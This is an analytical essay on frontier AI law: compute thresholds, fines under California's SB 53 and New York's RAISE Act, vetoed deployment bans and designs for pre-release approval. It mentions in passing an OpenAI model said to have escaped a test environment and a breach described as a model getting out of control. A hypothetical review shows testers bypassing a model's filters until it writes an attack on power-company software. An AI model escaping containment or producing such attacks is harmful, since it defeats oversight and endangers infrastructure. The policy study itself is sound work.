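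But hardly any of this measures how dangerous a model is in the sense that safety frameworks use. A system that could find and exploit unknown flaws in a power grid's software would pass if it answered the questions properly, while a small, harmless model that spoke too freely about Chinese politics would fail. The filing process shows that a government can screen hundreds of AI services without halting the industry. It provides much less evidence about whether officials could judge a model's ability to design a pathogen, because they have been assessing something different and easier.

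The filing requirement also applies at only one stage, when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. The Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without doing this, so internal deployment needs no filing. It is unclear whether a company that only publishes a model's weights for others to download has provided a service. Chinese developers release many of the best open models, and requiring filings for domestic chatbots does little to control who gets those models.

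### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life cycle, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives or rights. The Act does not require developers to complete these steps before release, so a company could in principle launch a system and finish its assessment later.

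The ministry can investigate and can order a company to stop or correct a violation. In that respect it has more power than any American state. But the maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A foreign developer would have little reason to fear the fine, though it might worry about its reputation with Korean customers and officials.

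### What a fine costs

New York's first fine of up to $1 million sounds large until one compares it with the revenue of the companies that might pay it. The smallest company that RAISE treats as a large developer earns just over $500 million a year:

$500 million ÷ 365 = about $1.37 million a day

The maximum fine for a first violation therefore equals about 17.5 hours of revenue, or 0.2% of the year's total. For a later violation, the maximum is $3 million, or a little over two days of revenue. The legislature originally set these amounts ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

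The $1 million fine is largest relative to revenue for the smallest company covered. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in about $137 million a day, and would cover the fine in under 11 minutes. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, which equals about one minute of each day's revenue for the smallest company covered.

It is fairer to compare the fine with what a company would lose by waiting than with its revenue, because revenue is not profit and most of it would come in without the new model. Suppose the company with $500 million in annual revenue could add 5% to its monthly revenue by releasing a new model. Its monthly revenue is about $41.7 million, so a month's delay would cost it about $2.1 million, twice the maximum first fine of $1 million. The fine would not deter this company even if it was certain to get caught. If the chance of getting caught is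 one in four, the expected fine is $250,000, about an eighth of what the company gains.

California's cap on fines applies to each violation, and the statute does not define how to count violations, so a prosecutor might win a larger total by alleging several. A single release could involve a breach of the framework, a misleading statement about it and a missing summary. The attorney general might also use the state's general law against unfair business practices to ask a court to halt an unlawful release, though SB 53 itself provides only for penalties. A company that is selling shares, or selling to banks and governments, would also have a strong incentive to avoid an official finding that it broke its own safety policy. These pressures probably do more than the fine to make the largest developers comply.

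The maximum European fine rises with a company's revenue. For the developer with $500 million in revenue, 3% would be $15 million, so the higher alternative of €15 million sets the limit. For the one with $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times New York's fine for a first violation. A fine of 3% equals about 11 days of revenue, so a short delay would be cheaper in many cases.

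### Models below the 10^26 line

A penalty applies only if the law covers the model. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all set their threshold at 10^26 operations, and according to Kaplan's December article, most Claude models of 2026 fell below it.

Anthropic could not rescue the laws' coverage by pointing out that they count reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Its figure already includes that later stage, according to a clarification that backslashN cites. If even one model, such as Mythos, exceeded the line, Anthropic itself remains a large frontier developer. But most of the duties then apply model by model:

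| Duty under SB 53 | Model above 10^26 | Same developer's model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the published safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish a report by the day of release | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of internal risks | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Encouraged, not required |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | Yes | Yes |

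The last row differs because the whistleblower section refers to "foundation models", which have no compute threshold. So if a safety employee at Anthropic believed that a smaller Claude model posed a catastrophic danger, the law would protect the employee for reporting it to the attorney general, but would not require Anthropic to publish anything about the model.

Anthropic and its main competitors also publish risk information on their smaller models, but they do so voluntarily. If a developer reached the frontier through better algorithms without ever training a model above 10^26 operations, it would have no duties under SB 53 at all, however capable its model or large its revenue.

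Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a model is above or below the compute threshold. SB 53 requires developers to report a model's release date, languages, intended uses and several other details, but not its training compute. Developers decide for themselves whether a model crosses the threshold, and the public learned how many Claude models were below it only because Anthropic chose to disclose this.

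The rules for counting computing power also leave room for argument. The state laws include the original training run and any later changes to the model. They do not mention the computing power that a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one, which is a common way to improve small models. The EU AI Act does count it. The Act's threshold is also ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed only the European threshold. Anthropic has not disclosed how many of its models used less than 10^25.

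#### How quickly the line goes out of date

Reason Foundation predicted this problem, warning that a fixed threshold would become a worse measure of the abilities it was meant to capture. It used an estimate that algorithms become twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when California enacted its law in September 2025 would need about 5.5 × 10^25 by December 2026. A 2024 study led by researchers at Epoch AI found that the compute language models need for a given performance halves about every eight months, which would lower the figure to about 3 × 10^25.

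Forecasters had worried more that the threshold would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. On those numbers, regulators would be overwhelmed with models far behind the frontier. Both problems can occur at once, as cheaper chips let more companies cross the threshold with ordinary models while the companies with the best algorithms build dangerous ones below it.

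The laws differ in how easily officials can fix this. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. It can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, for instance after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission must first notice the model, but it does not need to prove how much compute went into it.

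Only the legislature can change which developers California's SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general do so, but lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The state's Department of Technology must deliver the first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

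Those criteria conflict. A developer can predict its training compute, but compute is a poor guide to danger, and outsiders can rarely check the figure. Outsiders can test a model's abilities themselves, but only after its release. Annual revenue is known beforehand and easy to verify. A revenue threshold could cover a company whose efficient models fall outside the present definition, but it would also cover large companies whose models are harmless. If the department recommends any of these measures, the 10^26 threshold would still apply until the legislature passed an amendment.

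## Why do so few laws control the order of development?

American politicians have tried to require more than a report on the day of release. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. The legislatures of California and New York later voted to forbid the use or release of unreasonably dangerous models, but neither those bans nor Biden's order is in force today.

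### Three attempts

Biden's order, which the Federal Register printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training the largest models, so officials could learn of a training run before it began. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It set a much lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports quarterly, according to *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

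President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which described earlier AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever hindered innovation. Removing barriers is a weak reason for ending the reporting duty, since a report could not stop a training run. But Biden's order covered many other subjects, and Trump's did not single out the reports.

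In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a catastrophe and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If "an unreasonable risk" remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

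Under SB 1047, the developer judged the risk first, without needing any official's approval, and the attorney general could ask a court to overrule that judgment. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the first fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller models were just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings, and he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

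A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of the setting in which a model is used. He wasn't necessarily inconsistent, because a crude threshold does less damage when it only triggers a report. But the threshold can't be the whole reason the ban disappeared, since he could have asked for a ban with a better threshold.

New York's ban got further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE bill, passed both houses in June 2025. It forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to replace most of it. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), repeals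 the original text and does not include the ban.

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying at unreasonable risk | Yes | Removed |
| Does "deploy" include the developer's own use? | Yes, except for training, development and testing | No |
| Safeguards needed before deployment | "Appropriate" ones that prevent unreasonable risk | Those in the developer's own framework |
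| Court orders against violations | Yes | Removed |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | Covered only if they pass 10^26 operations themselves |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm's account, confirms that the amendments removed the ban. It also says they removed a yearly audit requirement, but that requirement was already gone when both houses passed the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in the bill as first introduced.

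Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law. So the ban seems to have been formally in force for about a week, and nobody is known to have used it.

Hochul's explanation in her approval message was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). This is a fair criticism of the ban, because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk. But the amendments deleted the ban instead of adding a definition, and left each developer to choose its own thresholds.

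### Laws usually apply to a sale or release

Outsiders can see when an AI system is released, but they usually can't see its training or internal deployment. If this explained how the laws are written, they would be strict about release and lenient about every earlier stage.

The laws put few limits on AI development before release. The EU's AI Act generally applies once a model reaches the market, and New York's amendments narrowed "deploy" to mean giving a model to someone else. Even the two stricter bills exempted training and testing from their bans, and neither ban would clearly have covered the OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

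But lawmakers can write rules for earlier stages when they want to. SB 1047 included duties that applied before training, and New York still requires developers to file their contact details before development. The explanation also doesn't account for why most of the laws are lenient about release, which is the easiest stage to regulate. Outside China, a developer doesn't need an official's consent to release a system.

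### Legislatures are slow, and early evidence is thin

Models change faster than laws do. The Senate version of RAISE dates from 27 March 2025, and the law takes effect 21 months later, on 1 January 2027. Between those dates, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections for the first time, and OpenAI built a model that met the company's Critical threshold.

Slow lawmaking is a better explanation for Congress than for the states. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that a federal agency would need a new act of Congress to set up a licensing system, because US courts expect Congress to clearly authorise such important rules. They also point out that governments have often acted only after a disaster. The US created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

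The states moved much faster. New York's legislature passed the ban 11 weeks after the Senate bill was introduced, and removing it took longer than that. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the bill's compute thresholds every year to keep up with the technology. Legislative delay doesn't explain why governors rejected bans that legislatures had already passed, though it might make a ban outdated.

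The British academic David Collingridge described a harder problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

The drafters of SB 1047 faced this dilemma. An early version gave lighter duties to developers that judged, before training a model, that they could rule out dangerous abilities in it. Committee amendments later removed that exemption, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The final bill called for precautions before training and an assessment of the model afterwards.

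If lawmakers respond to the dilemma by collecting information first, we would expect them to pass disclosure laws while the harms are uncertain and add restrictions once the harms are clear. California fits the first part of this pattern well, since Newsom asked for evidence and SB 53 mostly collects it. But a later California State Assembly analysis warned that waiting for stronger evidence might "even make mitigation impossible".

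It is too early to judge the second part. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gave lawmakers a concrete example of a model getting out of control, but it did not quickly produce a federal law. By late September, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

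### Officials have no accepted test

An official who blocks a company from releasing a model needs a reason that the company's lawyers can't easily refute, but there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic has had trouble showing whether its own models had crossed the thresholds it set, and an outside official would usually know less about those models than Anthropic does.

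This helps explain why the laws that did pass make developers describe their tests and results but set no pass mark. Biden's order had the same problem. It called for "standardized evaluations" of AI systems, but until officials had written guidance on testing, developers only had to report the results of any relevant tests they had run.

The state bans, however, did not need an agreed test. To decide whether a doctor or manufacturer took an unreasonable risk, courts often hear evidence about what a careful person would have done. SB 1047 listed factors for courts to consider, and one of the factors was whether a developer's safety protocol was worse than those of companies with similarly powerful models. A law could also make the developer prove that its model is safe, so that a lack of good tests would count against release instead of in favour of it.

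The US government also forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 without waiting for a published test. The lack of a test makes a refusal harder to defend and probably makes careful legislators reluctant to promise one, but it has not stopped officials from acting when they were worried enough.

### Would a licence violate free speech?

US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. A law that required developers to get a licence before publishing a model might be a prior restraint.

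The argument against a licence draws on a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish. US arms-export rules required a licence. Bernstein argued that the program was academic expression, and a federal district court agreed. An appeals court later protected source code, which programmers read and write, but not object code, which only instructs a machine. That decision is not binding precedent. A developer of open models could still argue that it publishes weights for the same reason Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, which is to let other researchers study and build on the work.

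Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. This seems plausible, because weights resemble object code. Nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what their author meant. Even if the amendment does cover weights, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system that gives developers enough procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected.

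Scher and co-authors are much less optimistic about keeping AI research secret by law. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, which it could rarely do for a research paper. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, so the study may be biased towards finding restrictions lawful. That makes their doubts about secrecy more convincing than their confidence about licences.

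Whoever is right about the law, free speech explains little of why so few laws control the order of development. Newsom's veto message doesn't mention it. A limit on training or internal use would interfere with publication much less than a limit on release, so it should be easier to defend, but states have been even less willing to pass one. Disclosure duties can also raise free-speech problems, but New York still passed RAISE's reporting rules. The federal government might attack those rules as "compelled speech", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

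### States fear losing companies or being overruled

Newsom noted near the start of his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor in that position has a strong reason to avoid rules that other states don't have. New York then adopted most of California's text, and Illinois followed. Tech:NYC, an industry group, welcomed the result in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

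New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. This weakens a developer's threat to leave, because moving its offices to Texas would not free it from the law unless it also gave up its customers in New York. But the state would lose jobs and tax revenue, and a governor may care more about those than about whether the company escapes the law.

A state also risks having its law overridden, because a valid federal statute takes priority over conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws, though whether an order can do this is disputed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state laws, and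 it has contested every federal attempt since the order.

Fear of being overridden doesn't fit the dates well. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 more than a year before that order, and he wrote that a California-only law might well be justified. Hochul signed RAISE a week after the order, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). That fear also doesn't explain why the states kept disclosure duties but dropped bans, because a federal law could override both.

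Federal preemption of state laws could matter much more in future. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State laws already cover development least, and if Congress passed the draft, a state could not require a developer to meet safety conditions before training a model. It might still be able to set conditions for release.

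In return, the draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks under federal law, and they could face fines of up to $1 million a day for violating the bill's safety requirements. A month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called overriding the states a "generational mistake", because states could no longer respond to new dangers themselves.

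### Developers lobby against gates

Industry lobbyists asked Hochul to remove the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, and she agreed, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons artificial intelligence as Gov Hochul signs stack* (2025). eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that some of the groups that pressed for changes to the bill had held fundraisers for her. City & State (2025) called her proposed amendments "a complete rewrite" of the bill. Legislators restored some of what she had cut, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the ban.

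Developers disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules instead. Elon Musk supported it. Even Anthropic, the most safety-minded of the large developers at the time, asked the legislature to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. That power did more than any other part of the bill to control the order of development, because a state that can act only after a disaster cannot make developers wait. After amendments partly narrowed it, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

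Some of the industry's political spending is public. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A few months later the fund announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, who had sponsored RAISE in New York's Assembly and was running for Congress. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI regulation. Both funds are meant to influence elections, and nobody has shown that any of the money paid for the removal of the ban.

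Lobbying fits the timing better than the other explanations do. Legislators passed both bans in open votes, and both failed when the decision moved to a governor and lobbyists had only one person to persuade. In New York, reporters also linked the lobbying to the specific sentence that was deleted.

But the developers didn't get everything they wanted. California, New York and Illinois all passed disclosure laws, and the Illinois law includes an audit. Lobbyists also needed arguments that a governor could repeat in public, and they had good ones, since nobody had defined an unreasonable risk and the state had an industry to protect. Lobbying against the two state bans most likely succeeded because these objections were already persuasive.

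### Do these explanations fit China?

China makes companies complete a filing before they open a chatbot to the public, so whatever prevents gates elsewhere did not prevent this one.

Chinese law also applies mainly at release, and it exempts companies that don't offer a service to the public. The explanation that regulators lack accepted tests fits China too, because the filing process covers what a chatbot writes, which is easy to test, but not whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The Collingridge dilemma was less of an obstacle in China because the authorities had censored the internet for decades and knew which harms they wanted to prevent before chatbots arrived.

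Slowness was much less of a problem in China, where the internet regulator published draft rules in April 2023 and the final version took effect that August without a vote in a legislature. Concern for industry did play a part. The final rules were softer than the draft, and they added the exemption for companies that don't serve the public. Chinese companies can lobby officials, but they can't threaten to fund an opponent in an election.

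The American law of prior restraint and the dispute over federal override of state laws are specific to the United States. Neither constrained the European Union, which wrote one law for all its members and still lets developers release a model without official approval. The US could therefore settle both disputes in favour of regulation and still not require approval before release.

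## How would a mandatory gate before release work?

A mandatory gate can be lenient or strict. A waiting period is the most lenient kind, because it gives officials time to examine a model but no power to refuse it. A stricter law would let the developer go ahead unless an official objected. The strictest design is approval regulation, under which the developer may not proceed until an official gives approval based on test results.

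Researchers have been working on the strictest design since 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed safety standards, a register so that officials know which models exist, and enforcement, possibly through licences. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed that the largest AI projects need one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. Belfield would begin with notices of training runs and add approvals over time. Mark and Scher point to nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it.

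In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies US drug approval, and Carson Ezell thought that simply copying drug approval would suit AI badly because the product is hard to define, several companies may shape it, its harms can spread, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst ones. They suggested learning from lighter regulation first.

Two bills from July 2026 are detailed enough to compare with these designs, and neither would require developers to get approval before release. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would combine public reports, private inspectors and emergency powers for the Commerce Department. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate) would create a waiting period.

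### Which models does the gate cover?

Reviewing every model before release would waste most of the effort on harmless ones. Salvador listed filtering these out early as one of the main difficulties.

The FRONTIER Act covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. (The text prints this as "10✖26", which read literally is 260.) Its heaviest duties fall on "very large" developers, which over the previous three years had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company can look these figures up before it trains anything. But the bill lets officials raise the thresholds and not lower them. Officials are more likely to need to lower them, because Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models fell below 10^26. Belfield, whose scheme also relies on compute, accepted that large improvements in algorithms would weaken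 the case for it.

Warner's bill applies to a model that performs very well, or "could be modified" to do so, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Because it goes by ability, it would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. However, a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied, and somebody could probably modify almost any strong coding model into a dangerous one. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would work out which abilities count, and developers could contest the need to register a model.

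Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by selecting companies by their spending, then requiring a short screening test of every new model those companies build. Only models that scored above a set level would go to full review. This would still miss a dangerous model from a company that spends little, so officials would also need the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

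### Before training, internal use or release?

Before training, a regulator has only forecasts of what the model will do. Belfield suggests that a developer could submit a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, covering the abilities it expects, its security and its plans for testing. Outside assessors could comment on it. The regulator would mainly check whether the company is prepared. Refusing approval before training would also be easier than refusing it at release, when the developer has already spent months of computing on the model and will press officials hard to let it through.

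A company might try to train in secret. To prevent this, Belfield would let only companies that accept oversight gather the huge numbers of chips needed for a frontier training run. Auditors could then send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that responded late might be busy with an unreported run.

It is hard to decide when internal use starts, because engineers use a model constantly while they build it. A law could set the start at the point where the model first does ordinary company work or can reach the internet or the company's source code. OpenAI already holds a safety review at roughly that point. In September 2026, ARI and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally", and for standards set by the government instead of the companies (ARI, 2026).

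Neither bill would require permission for internal use. Warner's waiting period is measured back from the day a model goes on the market, so a company could use the model internally for a year first. The FRONTIER Act would require a confidential summary of internal risks, normally every three months, and would let the commerce secretary suspend internal use, or even development, in an emergency.

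### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In 2025 Anthropic could neither show that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help with biological weapons nor rule it out. A law that required officials to prove danger would have let the company release the model without extra safeguards, while one that required developers to prove safety would have made it add safeguards or wait.

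Unlike approval regulation, which puts the burden on the developer, the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers put it on the government. The commerce secretary has to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" and, if the developer asks for a hearing, show that adequate evidence supports the order.

The law must also define what is safe enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, private inspectors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe:

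1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion of expected harm

The benefits are twice the expected harm, so the model could pass. It would fail under a fixed limit, such as a maximum 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that large. The balancing test also lets large profits and savings for some people make up for a danger to everyone else.

Nobody can currently estimate either probability with much confidence, which was one of Carpenter and Ezell's objections. So a regulator would probably have to list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each requires, much as companies' own frameworks do. The FRONTIER Act moves toward this by directing the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for those frameworks within 180 days. Demanding requirements would leave developers less freedom to choose their own thresholds.

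### Who runs the tests?

The developer knows its model best but has the most to gain from a good result, so most proposals add someone else.

Warner chose the National Security Agency to do the testing. Developers would have to give its AI security centre the model's weights and the software needed to run it. The agency would also run a test site where operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, could see before a model's release how it affects their systems. This would make Project Glasswing's idea of letting defenders go first a regular part of government testing.

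An older bill by Senator Josh Hawley would put the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's most powerful computers, in charge of market approvals. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, industry and civil-liberties groups are likely to question why an energy agency should have that role.

Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would hire private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. A verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The department could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

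A verifier might have only a handful of possible customers, and it would be reluctant to upset a developer that provided a third of its income. The bill requires the department to write rules on conflicts of interest and Congress's audit office to report every year on whether verifiers are independent enough.

Verifiers would report at least every six months, but the bill would not require a report before each release. A developer could launch a model the day after one report and wait months for the next. If the verifier decided that new abilities had made its earlier findings invalid, it would have to report within seven days. The system would also start slowly. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the department licensed the first verifier that October, very large developers would have until October 2028 to hire one.

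### How long does the reviewer have?

Warner's bill allows at least 21 days, compared with up to 30 under the present voluntary review. Three weeks is enough to attack a model's filters or repeat a short trial like the one Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4, but not to run a laboratory study that takes months. Testers would need access during training, as Belfield suggests, to do that work, and could use the final weeks to check the finished model.

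The law also has to say what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. Let *p* be the chance that a model still under review is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do, and *D* the cost of holding back a harmless model for another month. If the extra month would reveal the danger, it is better to hold the model when:

***p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D***

If delaying a release by a month costs $50 million and the possible harm is $1 billion, the release should wait when the chance of that harm is above about 4.8%. For a possible harm of $100 billion, that threshold falls to 0.05%. Automatic approval therefore makes sense for models with modest abilities but is reckless for the most dangerous ones.

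If a missed deadline means automatic refusal, an official can keep a harmless model off the market by doing nothing. One solution is to pass a late case to a more senior official, who must publish a decision within, say, ten days. The law should also limit how often a reviewer can pause the deadline to ask for more information. Otherwise a question on the last day could turn a 45-day review into a 90-day one.

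### Refusals and appeals

The FRONTIER Act has no refusals as such, but its emergency orders are the most detailed stopping procedure in either bill:

1. The commerce secretary issues a provisional order against a model. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
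3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order and gives written reasons.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. To renew it, the secretary must make a new finding based on the current facts.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which must set a timetable within 10 days. The order normally stays in force in the meantime.

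A model could therefore be off the market for up to 45 days before a judge considered the evidence against it. Until then, the developer could appeal only to the department that issued the order. Disobeying the order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed it could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill's procedure would still be a big improvement on what happened in June 2026, when Anthropic lost Fable 5 under a directive that gave no specific details of the concern. It would be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could try to avoid it by citing another reason, such as foreigners' access to sensitive technology.

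Under approval regulation, a slow appeal would hurt the developer more, because the model stays off the market until it is approved. Mark and Scher do not expect constitutional rights to a fair procedure to be a serious obstacle, but they advise lawmakers to state exactly what rights a developer has and when they begin. A company that is refused a licence may have different rights from one that is losing a licence it already holds.

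### When does an update need a new review?

Developers change their models frequently, and a small change can matter a great deal. Removing a filter, for example, may make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. An approval should therefore cover a particular model, with its safeguards, offered in a particular way. A developer approved only to offer a model on its own servers would need a new approval to publish the weights.

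The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report after a "substantial modification". It defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The definition is circular because the developer has to know whether a change needs an assessment before it knows whether the rule applies. The Commerce Department would have to write clearer criteria. Google's dispute over Deep Think shows how easily a company and its critics can disagree about whether a change needs a new assessment.

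A regulator could instead repeat the screening test after every update and require a full review if the score rises by five points or more. The score should be compared with that of the last version that had a full review. If it were compared only with the previous update, a developer could make four updates of four points each and gain 16 points without any review. Measured from the last full review, the second update would bring the gain to eight points and trigger a new one.

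The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are well designed to prevent a developer from evading them by renaming a model. An order would normally also cover altered copies of the model and any later model trained mainly on its output.

### One model, from notice to decision

The choices are easier to judge together. Suppose a developer called Lakeside builds a model called Heron under a strict approval law that gives the regulator 30 days to object to a training run, 14 days to decide on internal use and 45 days to decide on release.

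| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Lakeside gives notice of the training run and submits its forecasts, security plan and testing plan. |
| 3 March | The regulator has not objected, so training begins. |
| 20 May | Heron exceeds the screening level for cyberattacks in a test during training. It now needs a full review. |
| 1 July | Training ends. Lakeside submits a safety case for internal use. |
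| 15 July | The regulator allows 300 employees to use Heron, with monitoring and without internet access. |
| 1 September | Lakeside applies for release. Government testers and an outside assessor get Heron with and without its filters. |
| 21 September | The testers get around the filters, and Heron writes a working attack on software that power companies use. The regulator stops the clock. |
| 6 October | Lakeside submits a better filter, and the remaining 25 days begin. |
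| 29 October | The regulator approves release on Lakeside's own servers. Power companies and software maintainers get access first. |
| 28 November | The public gets access. |

The public release comes 88 days after the application. The review takes 43 of those days, the repair 15 and the defenders' head start 30. If the regulator had refused on 29 October, Lakeside could have appealed or applied again with stronger safeguards.

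The screening test in May is the weakest point in this process. If it had missed Heron's ability, the model would not have gone through full review, and the testers might never have attacked its filters. Salvador counted reliable testing among the main difficulties for this reason. The law's only protection against a thief copying the weights in July is that it lets the regulator check Lakeside's security before training starts.

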